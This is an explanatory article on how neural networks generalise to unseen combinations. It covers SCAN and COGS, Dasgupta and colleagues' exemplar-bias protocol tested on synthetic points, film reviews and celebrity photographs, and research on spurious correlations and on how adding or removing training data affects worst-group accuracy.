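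However, people bring expectations to such a task. Lake and Baroni asked another 29 people to guess the meaning of seven invented instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen gave answers that fitted three assumptions: each word stands for one circle, the circles follow the order of the words, and different instructions have different meanings. The SCAN networks started from random weights and had no experience of any other language.

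The human results therefore show that the evidence is sufficient for a learner with suitable expectations, but not that a learner without them should succeed. The original "jump" result is best interpreted as applying to networks trained from scratch on a language with very few verbs, since the same kinds of network pass the test when the language has more.

### Practice at learning new words

In a 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni also tried to give a network the right expectations through training. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a long series of small language-learning tasks instead of one large one. Each task has its own randomly generated grammar. The network receives study examples with their answers, then must work out the answer to a new instruction. Because words change meaning from task to task, the network has to infer what they mean from the study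 examples instead of remembering what they meant in earlier tasks.

They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 of these tasks, then fixed its weights and gave it the test that people had taken. It averaged 92.9% over ten training runs, and the most systematic run got everything right. When they sampled that run's answers according to the probabilities it gave them, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human 80.7%. Some of this resemblance is by design, because the training answers included human-like mistakes at roughly the rate people had made them.

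On SCAN's "jump" split, the same transformer had an error rate of 99.27% after ordinary training and 0.22% after meta-learning. Lake and Baroni created the practice tasks by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words of the same type. This builds in some knowledge of which words belong together, which the original training data arguably lacked. On the split with longer outputs, however, the method's error rate was 100%. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the test items are unlike the study examples.

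Lake and Baroni also gave the test they had used with people to the language models of the time. GPT-4, with no special training for the test, had a best average of 58%, when they asked all ten questions at once and sorted the examples and questions by the length of their answers. It scored 39% when they asked the questions one at a time, and 14% when they asked them together but shuffled the order. A model applying a rule would not depend on the order of the examples. These results are for a 2023 model and don't show how current models would perform.

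### SCAN and its successors in 2025 and 2026

*Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) described the "jump" split as solved by several specialised approaches, though still difficult for conventional networks. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) reports that many methods now score almost perfectly on SCAN and similar tests, but they depend on extra training data or on drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work on a larger scale. The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), for instance, reaches 99.59% on SCAN without training on SCAN examples, but it needs a specification of the grammar. In the same study, transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer outputs and on new command templates.

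Starting from a pretrained language model does not remove the difficulty either. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) further trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on SCAN. They trained one version to imitate the correct answers piece by piece. They trained another the same way and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several complete answers to each command and received rewards for good ones.

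| Model and training | Longer outputs | "Turn left" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama, with reinforcement learning | up to 23.4% | up to 71.5% |
| Qwen, imitation | 18.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning | up to 22.7% | up to 79.1% |

The scores on longer outputs are close to the 20.8% that a small recurrent network reached in 2018. When the imitation-trained models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure that was common in training. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not remove it. The largest current models might do much better, but a high score would be hard to interpret because SCAN has been public since 2018 and could be in their training data.

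In COGS, a harder test from 2020, a network must turn English sentences into logical formulas. Some test sentences put a familiar word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and an object in the test. Others put a familiar type of phrase in a new position. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Several studies found that transformers usually pass the first kind of test and fail the second, and some researchers concluded that transformers are inherently poor at handling new structures.

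Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, propose a simpler explanation, which is that networks trained on COGS see much more variety in words than in structures. The dataset has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set but still kept phrases like "on the plate" out of the subject position. Accuracy on the withheld structure rose from 1.7% to 55.4% with the addition of participles ("a dog eating a bone"), adjectives and relative clauses, and to 69.3% with plural nouns. New verb tenses, which add no variety to noun phrases, made little difference. Two invented phrase structures then helped raise accuracy to 92.4%. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds had no effect, so the improvement did not come from the amount of data.

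The dispute over whether these tests are fair also extends to COGS. Moisio and colleagues discuss a 2019 definition by Geiger and colleagues, under which a test is fair only if the training data includes every operation with every form of input that the operation will receive in the test. This allows a test to put a new noun in a familiar role, but not a new phrase structure. Moisio and colleagues consider the definition too strict, because people readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered.

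To compare words and structures on equal terms, they also built 120 versions of SCAN, all but one about the same size. Each version withheld a verb, a way of combining a verb with a direction, and a way of ordering three phrases. The versions differed in how many other items of each type they included. For all three types, accuracy on the withheld item rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as its type became more varied.

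Adding 90 new ways of combining verbs with directions raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when training included only ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when training included 90 extra verbs. Moisio and colleagues attribute the drop to having fewer examples of each structure, since the training set stayed the same size.

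## An experiment that tells rule-following from comparison with examples

Unlike SCAN, the colour-and-shape grid lets an experimenter compare networks trained on examples with a particular feature value with networks trained without them. In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment, the test item is always a green circle, whose correct name is "dax", and only the training set changes.

### Three training sets and one test item

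The table shows the answers expected from a rule-based learner and an exemplar-based learner, assuming that colour and shape are equally easy for each to learn. The exemplar-based learner gives one point for each shared value.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | dax or fep, equally likely | tie, 1 point each |
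| Zero-shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax, by 1 point to 0 |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | tie, 1 point each |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape both predict the names perfectly. A rule-based learner needs only one of them, so it calls a green circle a "dax" if it has settled on "green things are daxes" and a "fep" if it has settled on "circles are feps". For an exemplar-based learner, the two names tie. Both kinds of learner should therefore be right half the time, and a score far from 50% means that the learner picks up one feature more readily than the other.

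In the zero-shot condition, both training objects are diamonds, so shape cannot explain why they have different names. The rule-based learner uses colour and labels the green circle "dax". The exemplar-based learner gives the same label because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and has nothing in common with the fep. A high zero-shot score therefore shows that a network has learned to use colour and can still do so when the shape is unfamiliar, but not that it has learned a rule.

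Partial exposure adds a purple circle to the zero-shot set. The colour rule still gives "dax", but the new object is a fep with the same shape as the test item, so the exemplar-based learner no longer favours "dax" and the two labels tie.

The two kinds of learner therefore behave differently only under partial exposure, and the zero-shot condition is the baseline. If a network does well without having seen any circles, but worse after seeing purple ones, it is using shape even though colour alone would be enough.

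### Keeping the amount of data the same

The real experiments use many examples of each combination. Two probabilities describe how Dasgupta and colleagues fill the grid:

- π₀ is the probability that a purple object is a circle.
- π₁ is the probability that a green object is a circle.

More generally, each is the share of one class's examples in which the distractor takes its second value. In all three conditions, π₁ = 0, so the training data contains no green circles.

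| Condition | π₀ | π₁ | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Purple circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Partial exposure | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Half of every training set is green and half is purple, so neither name is more common and favouring one doesn't help a network. Every condition also has the same total number of examples, so under partial exposure the purple circles replace half of the purple diamonds instead of adding to them. A lower score there therefore cannot result from a smaller training set or from an excess of feps.

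These proportions change what an exemplar-based learner should answer. Conaway and Kurtz (2016), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, explain that Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model adds up the similarity between a new item and every stored example of a category. Suppose the training set has 300 green and 300 purple objects. By the simple point score, the green circle gets 300 points for "dax" in both conditions, but its points for "fep" rise from none in the zero-shot condition to 150 under partial exposure. The lead shrinks but does not disappear, so the exact tie holds only when there is one example of each kind. The balanced design therefore predicts that exemplar-based learners will do worse under partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition, but not that they will fall to 50%.

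### Two measures of bias

Dasgupta and colleagues turn the three scores into two measures. In both, accuracy means the proportion of green circles that a network calls "dax", averaged over training runs:

feature-level bias = accuracy in cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in zero-shot − accuracy in partial exposure

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5, for a learner that always follows the distractor, to 0.5, for one that always follows the label feature. Dasgupta and colleagues abbreviate exemplar bias to EvR, for "exemplar versus rule", and give its range as 0 to 1. A learner that follows the rule has an exemplar bias of 0. If a network named 95% of the green circles correctly in the zero-shot condition and 65% under partial exposure, its exemplar bias would be 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30.

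Interpreting a network's exemplar bias requires allowing for its behaviour in cue conflict. A network that learns shape much more easily than colour may do badly under partial exposure because it responds so strongly to circles, and its exemplar bias will then partly reflect that response.

A network can also have an exemplar bias of 0 without having learned a rule. One that called everything "fep" would score 0% in both conditions, so the difference would be 0. The measure makes sense only for networks that do well in the zero-shot condition.

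Dasgupta and colleagues also argued, in an early version of the paper, that a purely exemplar-based learner should do equally well in cue conflict and under partial exposure, so better performance under partial exposure would indicate some use of a rule. The balanced training sets weaken this inference. With 600 examples, the point score is 300 to 300 in cue conflict and 300 to 150 under partial exposure, so a learner that only added up similarities would also do better under partial exposure.

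### Points on a plane

Dasgupta and colleagues first measured exemplar bias in models whose workings are known, to check that it measures what they intended. They replaced the coloured shapes with points on a plane, where horizontal position is the label feature and vertical position is the distractor. Purple corresponds to the left and green to the right, while diamonds correspond to the bottom and circles to the top.

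Each combination is a cloud of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The clouds are centred at (3, −3) for green diamonds, (−3, −3) for purple diamonds and (−3, 3) for purple circles. The test points come from the empty corner, around (3, 3). The main text gives 300 points per class, but an appendix lists a training set of 75. All results are averages over 20 runs.

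The two directions are equally easy to learn, because swapping them would leave the task unchanged. Accuracy in cue conflict was therefore at chance, so feature-level bias cannot explain any exemplar bias in this experiment.

Logistic regression, a linear model, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and classifies a point by the sign of the total, so it can only learn a straight-line boundary. It had an exemplar bias of zero, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to this restriction.

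That explanation is incomplete, because a straight line can also produce the wrong answer. The diagonal line on which the horizontal coordinate exceeds the vertical one by 3 separates the green diamonds from both purple clouds, but it puts the green circles on the purple side. This diagonal is only about 2.1 units from the nearest cloud centre, while the upright line through the middle, which ignores shape, is 3 units away. Logistic regression tends to produce boundaries well away from the training points, which here favours the rule.

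Dasgupta and colleagues then gave the model a third input, proportional to the product of the two coordinates. The product lets the model treat a combination as more than the sum of its two values, so the boundary can curve. This model had a substantial exemplar bias. They tried two penalties that discourage large weights. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, shrinks weights but usually doesn't remove them, and it reduced the bias. An L1 penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, tends to set unnecessary weights to exactly zero, and it reduced the bias to zero. In this family of models, the exemplar bias therefore falls as the model relies on fewer features.

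**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process predicts the class of a new point from its similarity to the training points, which makes it a natural stand-in for an exemplar-based learner. The version in this experiment measures the similarity of two points at distance *d* as

*K* = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the lengthscale, sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted the lengthscale to the data, which gave 5.2, and also fixed it at other values. The formula gives these similarities between the centre of the test cloud and the centres of the training clouds:

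| Lengthscale | Green diamonds (dax) | Purple circles (fep) | Purple diamonds (fep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5.2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 8.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

With a long lengthscale, the model's output can only change gradually across the plane, so the trend from purple on the left to green on the right tends to continue into the empty corner. When the lengthscale is short, its output at a test point depends almost entirely on the nearest training points, and under partial exposure the green diamonds and purple circles are equally close on average. Exemplar bias grew as the lengthscale shrank.

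The neural networks used ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The smallest network had a single layer of two units, and its exemplar bias lay between those of the linear model and the Gaussian process with the fitted lengthscale. Widening the layer to 16 units increased the bias. Arranging 16 units in four layers of four gave about the same bias as the single layer of 16.

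Deeper networks can usually represent more complicated functions than shallow ones with the same number of units. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that a network needs some capacity for complicated boundaries to behave like an exemplar-based learner, but that more capacity does not necessarily strengthen this behaviour. Three network sizes are weak evidence for a general claim about width and depth, and an appendix contradicts the main text by describing the 16-unit network as having the lowest exemplar bias. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which properties of a model control the bias.

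The results for the linear models and Gaussian processes are more reliable, because the mathematics of those models is an independent reason to expect them. They do not show whether networks trained on real data behave the same way. Dasgupta and colleagues then tested networks on film reviews and photographs of faces, and ran a separate control for the correlation between shape and name that partial exposure creates.

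### A different rule that fits the same data

The protocol's prediction for a rule-based learner depends on an assumption about which rule it will choose. Under partial exposure, "an object is a dax only if it is green and not a circle" fits every training example as well as "an object is a dax if it is green" does. A learner using the longer rule would call every green circle a fep. If the same learner used the colour rule in the zero-shot condition, where the training examples include no circles, its exemplar bias would be 1, the highest possible value, even though it never compared anything with a stored example.

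Dasgupta and colleagues exclude this case by defining a rule-based learner as one that uses the fewest features that account for the labels. The colour rule needs one feature and the longer rule needs two. In their conference slides, they describe the question behind exemplar bias as whether a learner prefers a "simple or complex decision boundary". This describes the measure more accurately than the name "exemplar bias" does, because it covers learners that follow complicated rules as well as those that compare examples.

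The number of features a rule uses also depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose part of a network's representation is a conjunction, active only for green diamonds. The rule "if this part is active, answer dax" then uses a single feature and gives "fep" for a green circle. In the experiment with points on a plane, the experimenters chose the features themselves. Networks that work with text or photographs construct their own features, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to build rule-based and exemplar-based models for comparison in those settings.

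The training data is also consistent with the longer rule. A high exemplar bias is therefore a defect only if the simple rule holds outside the training data. The experimenters know that it does, but the network's training data doesn't include that information.

### What people do

The protocol is interesting partly because of the contrast with people. Dasgupta and colleagues say that people in the partial-exposure condition typically answer "dax", as a rule-based learner would. They cite no study for this and collected no new data, although they encourage readers to try the task themselves. Their prediction that people will answer "fep" in the cue-conflict condition has more support. It is based on research on early word learning, which has found that people tend to extend a new name to objects of the same shape.

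In a related experiment by Conaway and Kurtz, thirty students learned to sort squares that varied in size and shading into two categories. One category occupied two opposite corners of the range, such as small dark squares and large light ones, and the other occupied a third corner. The students trained on six squares over 96 trials, with feedback. The two squares from the smaller category appeared twice as often as the others to keep the categories balanced. The students then classified 49 squares without feedback, including nine from the fourth corner, which they had not seen in training.

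Those nine squares were closer to the larger category. The central square was, on average, 1.67 units from members of the larger category and 3 units from members of the smaller one. Twenty students mostly chose the larger category. Nine put at least six of the nine squares in the smaller category, and one student fell in between.

The nine students' answers are a problem for any account in which people simply choose the category with the closest examples. The other twenty students' answers are not clear evidence for such an account, because a rule would produce the same answers. The rule "small light squares belong to one category and all other squares to the other" fits the training set and puts the empty corner in the larger category. The nine students' answers fit a different rule, which groups squares by whether size and shading go together as they do in the larger category.

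This experiment shows that people with the same training can fill an empty corner in opposite ways. It does not directly test Dasgupta and colleagues' claim. Colour alone explains the names under partial exposure, but no single feature explains the categories here, so the experiment cannot show whether people prefer a one-feature rule when one is available. Until someone runs the partial-exposure task with people, how they would answer remains a plausible expectation.

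### What answers can reveal about a mechanism

Psychologists have long found it hard to tell from people's answers whether they use rules or examples. Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, warn that conclusions about people's strategies depend heavily on the technique used to identify them. *The Categorization Task is Insufficient to Distinguish between Strategies* argues that typical categorisation experiments cannot reliably separate the two strategies because rule-based and similarity-based models so often make similar predictions.

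The Generalized Context Model stores every example, but Conaway and Kurtz explain that it can also weight each feature by the attention it receives. If all the attention goes to colour, shape no longer affects the distance between objects. The model would then call the green circle a dax under partial exposure and have an exemplar bias of zero, despite being the standard exemplar model. Dasgupta and colleagues use "exemplar-based" more narrowly, for learners that compare examples across all features. Their measure can detect whether an irrelevant feature affects the answer, but not whether the learner has stored its examples.

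A recent dispute about language models has the same structure. Jian and Manning had found that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish individual verbs within those classes. They took this as evidence that the model learns abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested the inference on simulated learners that cannot form abstractions at all. For each verb, the learner estimates how likely a given word is to appear with it as

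(*c* + *k*) / (*n* + 1,000*k*),

where *c* is the number of times that the word has appeared with the verb, *n* is the number of observations of the verb, and 1,000 is the size of the vocabulary. No information passes from one verb to another. The number *k* controls how cautiously the learner responds, since a large *k* means that each observation changes the estimate only slightly.

When *k* was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs, but when *k* was 1, differences between the classes appeared first in 70%. The same kind of memoriser could therefore look like either sort of learner, depending on a single setting that has nothing to do with abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski conclude only that the order of learning is poor evidence about whether language models are memorisers.

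Their simulations examined the course of learning and did not test withheld combinations, so they do not refute Dasgupta and colleagues. The trials with linear models and Gaussian processes also offer some protection against this kind of error, because they show that learners known to rely on few features score low and those known to rely on local similarity score high. They cannot show that any network with a high score works like a Gaussian process.

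Houghton and Kapatsinski raise a deeper doubt about whether the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a network. Part of what a network learns about "give" is which words tend to accompany it, and many of the same words accompany "sell" but not "go". Learning about the individual verb therefore includes learning much of what places it in a class. If one set of weights holds both, there may be no fact about whether the network is using a stored example or an abstraction. Exemplar bias is still a valid measure of behaviour, since the drop in accuracy is real whatever causes it.

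Averages can also hide differences between individual people or networks. According to *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model both predicted people's average answers to new items extremely well, but each had difficulty predicting some individuals' patterns of answers. Conaway and Kurtz simulated their task with a small network called DIVA and found that training runs with identical settings tended to end in one of two opposite ways of classifying the empty corner. An average accuracy of 50% under partial exposure could therefore mean that every network was guessing, or that half had learned the colour rule and half had learned that green circles are feps. Exemplar bias would be the same in both cases, and only the scores of the separate runs would distinguish them.

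## Film reviews and face photographs, where discarding data helped

For the points on a plane, the two features were equally easy to learn, but in text and photographs one may be much easier than the other. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore ran the same three conditions on film reviews and photographs of faces. Networks again tended to do better on the withheld combination when the training data left out its distractor value altogether than when the data included that value only with the other label.

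### Film reviews

The reviews come from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), and the network classifies each one as positive or negative, so sentiment is the label feature. The distractor is whether the review contains the word "film", which appears in roughly half of the reviews and is no more common in positive ones than in negative ones.

Suppose the withheld combination is a positive review that contains "film". Then no positive training review contains the word in any of the three conditions. None of the negative ones contain it in the zero-shot condition, half do under partial exposure, and all do in cue conflict.

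Dasgupta and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long stretches of text, with one layer of 20 units. They trained it from 20 random starting points and dropped any run that scored below 80% on new reviews of the kinds it had trained on.

| Condition | Accuracy on the withheld combination |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |

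The exemplar bias is 0.84 − 0.301, or about 0.54, and the feature-level bias is about −0.3. The network classified reviews containing "film" well when the word was new, but after training in which the word appeared only in negative reviews, it misclassified most of the positive reviews that contained it.

A score of 30.1% is well below chance and lower than the simple point score predicts for an exemplar-based learner. The cue-conflict result suggests that "film" had more influence than an equally difficult distractor would have had, because detecting one word is much easier than judging sentiment. Part of the exemplar bias of 0.54 therefore reflects the choice of distractor, and a single pair of features cannot show how large that part is.

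The runs that passed the 80% screen must also have learned something about sentiment. Under partial exposure, a network that called every review with "film" negative and every other review positive would be right only 75% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues draw the same conclusion because the network scored higher under partial exposure than in cue conflict.

They also argue that partial exposure should not change a network's decision rule, because the rule from the zero-shot condition already classifies the added examples correctly. This is true of the coloured shapes, where colour is always clear. The argument is less convincing for reviews, because a network that scores 84% on sentiment misclassifies some of them. Under partial exposure, every training review containing the word "film" is negative, so using the word can reduce the training error, at least early on.

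### Face photographs

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, each labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. Dasgupta and colleagues chose six pairs of attributes that divide the photographs fairly evenly, so that each combination had plenty of examples.

In four of the pairs, the network had to tell men from women, and the distractor was an open mouth, high cheekbones, blond hair or arched eyebrows. In another, it had to detect an open mouth, with the person's sex as the distractor. In the last, it had to detect lipstick, with an open mouth as the distractor.

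They trained ResNets, convolutional networks with extra links that let information skip layers, in 18 sizes, with 10, 18 or 34 layers and six widths from 2 to 64. They trained each configuration 30 times, and the training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 40,000 photographs. They discarded runs that scored below 75% on new photographs of familiar combinations. Under partial exposure, a network that used only the distractor had to detect it perfectly to reach 75%, so this cutoff should also have removed most such networks.

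The networks did well in the zero-shot condition. For every pair of features, accuracy under partial exposure was lower or not significantly higher than in the zero-shot condition. The size of the exemplar bias varied widely between pairs and was related to how easily the networks learned each feature. For example, they learned "male" more easily than "high cheekbones", while "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick" were about equally difficult.

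To separate the two biases, Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts exemplar bias from feature-level bias. They first converted accuracies to logits, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. The line's intercept, which is the exemplar bias predicted when neither feature is easier to learn, was positive. Partial exposure therefore did some harm that the relative ease of the features does not explain.

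Six pairs are few for this kind of regression, especially as four share the same label feature, so the sign of the intercept is more informative than its exact value. The sign also matches the results on the plane, where the features were equally easy by design.

### The case of blond men

Blond men are rare in CelebA. Dasgupta and colleagues withheld all photographs of them from training, then tested the smallest ResNet, with 10 layers and a width of 2, on those photographs. They ran the experiment twice, once with sex as the label and once with hair colour.

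| Label feature | Neighbouring group | Accuracy on blond men with the group in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Blond women | 60.22% (± 7.27) | 75.12% (± 3.09) |
| Hair colour | Men who are not blond | 49.78% (± 3.76) | 68.16% (± 3.34) |

When the network learns to tell men from women and its training set includes blond women, every blond person it sees is a woman. It then treats blond hair as evidence for "woman" and misclassifies more blond men. Without the blond women, hair colour no longer helps to predict the label. The same problem occurs when the label is hair colour, because no man in the training set is blond. In both cases the 95% confidence intervals (in brackets) do not overlap.

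Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as generalising better after discarding a whole group, but they replaced the group, keeping the number of examples and the balance of labels the same in every condition. When they removed blond women from the training set, they added more photographs of other women. Deleting the blond women without replacing them would leave a smaller training set with more men than women, and the benefit might be smaller.

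The comparison also covers only blond men. A network trained without blond people might do worse on blond women, who are far more common in the collection.

### Does the network simply follow a correlation?

Partial exposure creates a correlation between the distractor and the label. This cannot happen in the zero-shot condition, where the distractor never varies. Researchers call a correlation spurious if it holds in the training data but does not reflect what determines the answer. If the harm depended only on the strength of the spurious correlation, exemplar bias would add little to what researchers already knew.

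Dasgupta and colleagues calculate the strength of the correlation from π₀ and π₁, the shares of purple and of green objects that are circles:

ρ = α / √(β(1 − β)), with α = (π₀ − π₁)/2 and β = (π₀ + π₁)/2.

Here β is the share of circles in the whole training set, and α is half the difference between the two colours. Partial exposure has π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0, so α and β are both 0.25 and

ρ = 0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.58.

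The control condition has π₀ = 0.825 and π₁ = 0.25. This gives α = 0.2875 and β = 0.5375, so

ρ = 0.2875 / √(0.5375 × 0.4625) ≈ 0.58.

The correlation is the same, but the training sets are quite different:

| | Green diamonds | Green circles (tested) | Purple diamonds | Purple circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exposure | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Control | 37.5% | 12.5% | 8.75% | 41.25% |

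The harm on CelebA disappeared when the control mixture replaced partial exposure. Accuracy was close to the zero-shot score for all the pairs, and the fitted line had an intercept of zero. The harm also fell sharply on the plane in mixtures with the same correlation. The value of ρ alone therefore cannot predict how a network will perform on the tested combination.

The control is weaker evidence about the cause of the harm, because one in eight of its training examples is a green circle, the combination being tested. Networks trained on green circles should do better on them whatever the correlation. Circles also predict the label less reliably in the control, where only 77% of them are feps, than under partial exposure, where all of them are. A network that responded to this percentage rather than to ρ would also do better in the control.

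No mixture in this design avoids the problem. If training contains no green circles, then π₁ = 0 and α = β, which reduces the formula to ρ = √(β/(1 − β)). This value rises with the share of circles, so partial exposure is the only training set without green circles that gives 0.58. With equal numbers of green and purple objects, any other training set with the same correlation must include some green circles, the tested combination.

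Adding examples of the missing combination or removing some of the purple circles would weaken the correlation, but it is unclear which works better. Dasgupta and colleagues report in their main text that adding the missing examples leads to more rule-like behaviour. In an appendix, however, they describe the opposite for points on the plane and find no clear difference for CelebA.

### Why removing data from large groups can help

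Research on spurious correlations usually starts from training data in which every combination of label and distractor appears, but some are rare. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any one combination. Worst-group error is the error rate on that combination.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this measure changes with network size. They trained ResNets to recognise blond hair in CelebA, giving extra weight to photographs from rare groups. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group in the test set. Large networks that fitted the training set perfectly misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, blond men, even though their average error was lower.

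Their explanation is that large networks tend towards solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples and the distractor agrees with the label in 900. A network that relies on the distractor has to memorise the other 100. The label feature is the right one to use, but if it is unclear in 20% of the examples, a network that relies on it has to memorise 200, so relying on the distractor is the easier way to fit the data.

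Subsampling removes examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size. In this illustration it leaves 200 examples, 100 of which disagree with the distractor. The network would still have to memorise 100 examples if it relied on the distractor, but only 40 if it relied on the label feature. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a linear model with extra noise inputs it can use to memorise examples.

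On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on everything. Their average errors were almost identical, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Giving rare examples more weight does not work as well for large networks. Once a model can fit every training example, the weights no longer affect the boundary it eventually reaches, at least in the linear models analysed.

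*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometrical explanation. It analyses linear models that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points on either side, so the outermost points of each group determine its position. A larger sample from a bell curve usually extends further from the mean. The largest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9. With one feature and two classes of these sizes, the boundary moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the smaller class. Subsampling the larger class makes the extremes similar and moves the boundary back.

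When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts towards the distractor instead of moving sideways. If the data have sharp limits, as in a uniform distribution, the outermost points of a large and a small sample are almost the same, so none of this happens and discarding data has no advantage.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also compared ordinary training with subsampling on CelebA and on Waterbirds, an image set in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land.

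| Dataset and training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all data | 89% | 63% |
| Waterbirds, subsampling | 93% | 88% |
| CelebA, all data | 95% | 36% |
| CelebA, subsampling | 91% | 83% |

The subsampled models still learned from the discarded photographs, because the network was first trained on the full dataset and only its final layer was retrained on the balanced subset. The improvement suggests that the network had already learned the features it needed, and that the imbalance mainly affected how the final layer used them.

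These explanations support the idea that less data can be better, but they do not fully account for the harm under partial exposure. Dasgupta and colleagues found no increase in exemplar bias as their ResNets grew, whereas Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks relied more on the distractor. The remedies also differ. Subsampling needs at least a few examples of every combination, because matching the other groups to an empty one would leave no data. Removing a neighbouring group can be done even when there are no photographs of the combination that matters.

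### When adding correct data hurts

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that extra examples can raise a model's error even if all their labels are correct. Its simplest case is a linear model that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. The model's weights are those with the smallest sum of squares among all the weights that fit the data.

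Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and some third number. The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), which fixes the third weight but doesn't constrain the other two, so the model sets them both to 0. This is correct only for the second weight. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is now wrong.

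If λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the first two inputs vary in the test data, the extra example changes the average squared error from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is an increase whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. Further examples that determine all the weights would remove the error. The harm comes from data that rule out the model's old solution but do not determine the right one.

Adversarial training adds slightly altered images chosen to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on altered images from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 95.2% to 87.3%. The drop in ordinary accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by having a normally trained network label 500,000 extra images and including these in the adversarial training. This gave 91.8% accuracy on ordinary images and 58.5% on altered ones.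 Adding rotated and shifted images did not reduce ordinary accuracy, so augmentation is not always harmful.

Dasgupta and colleagues see their result as an extension of this work, because their added examples are ordinary photographs, not ones chosen to fool a network. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues found something similar with chest X-rays. They used nine diagnostic labels and four public image collections, treating each collection as a hospital. For each label, they trained one network on images from one hospital and another on images from two, then tested both networks on images from both hospitals.

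Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or 43%. With the size of the training set held fixed, the figure rose to 51%. These drops are surprising because the added images came from a hospital that was part of the test.

The hospital acts as a distractor in this experiment. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the images in one collection and 1.31% in another, so a network trained on both can improve its guesses by recognising the source. A network could tell one pair of hospitals from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose on images where guessing from the hospital gave the right answer and fell on the rest, which is what we would expect if the networks were using this shortcut.

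Unlike in partial exposure, these training sets contained every combination of hospital and diagnosis, so uneven proportions were enough to cause harm. But data from the second hospital helped in the other 61 cases. The models were also poor at finding some diseases, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% for pneumonia, so the results are limited evidence about better systems.

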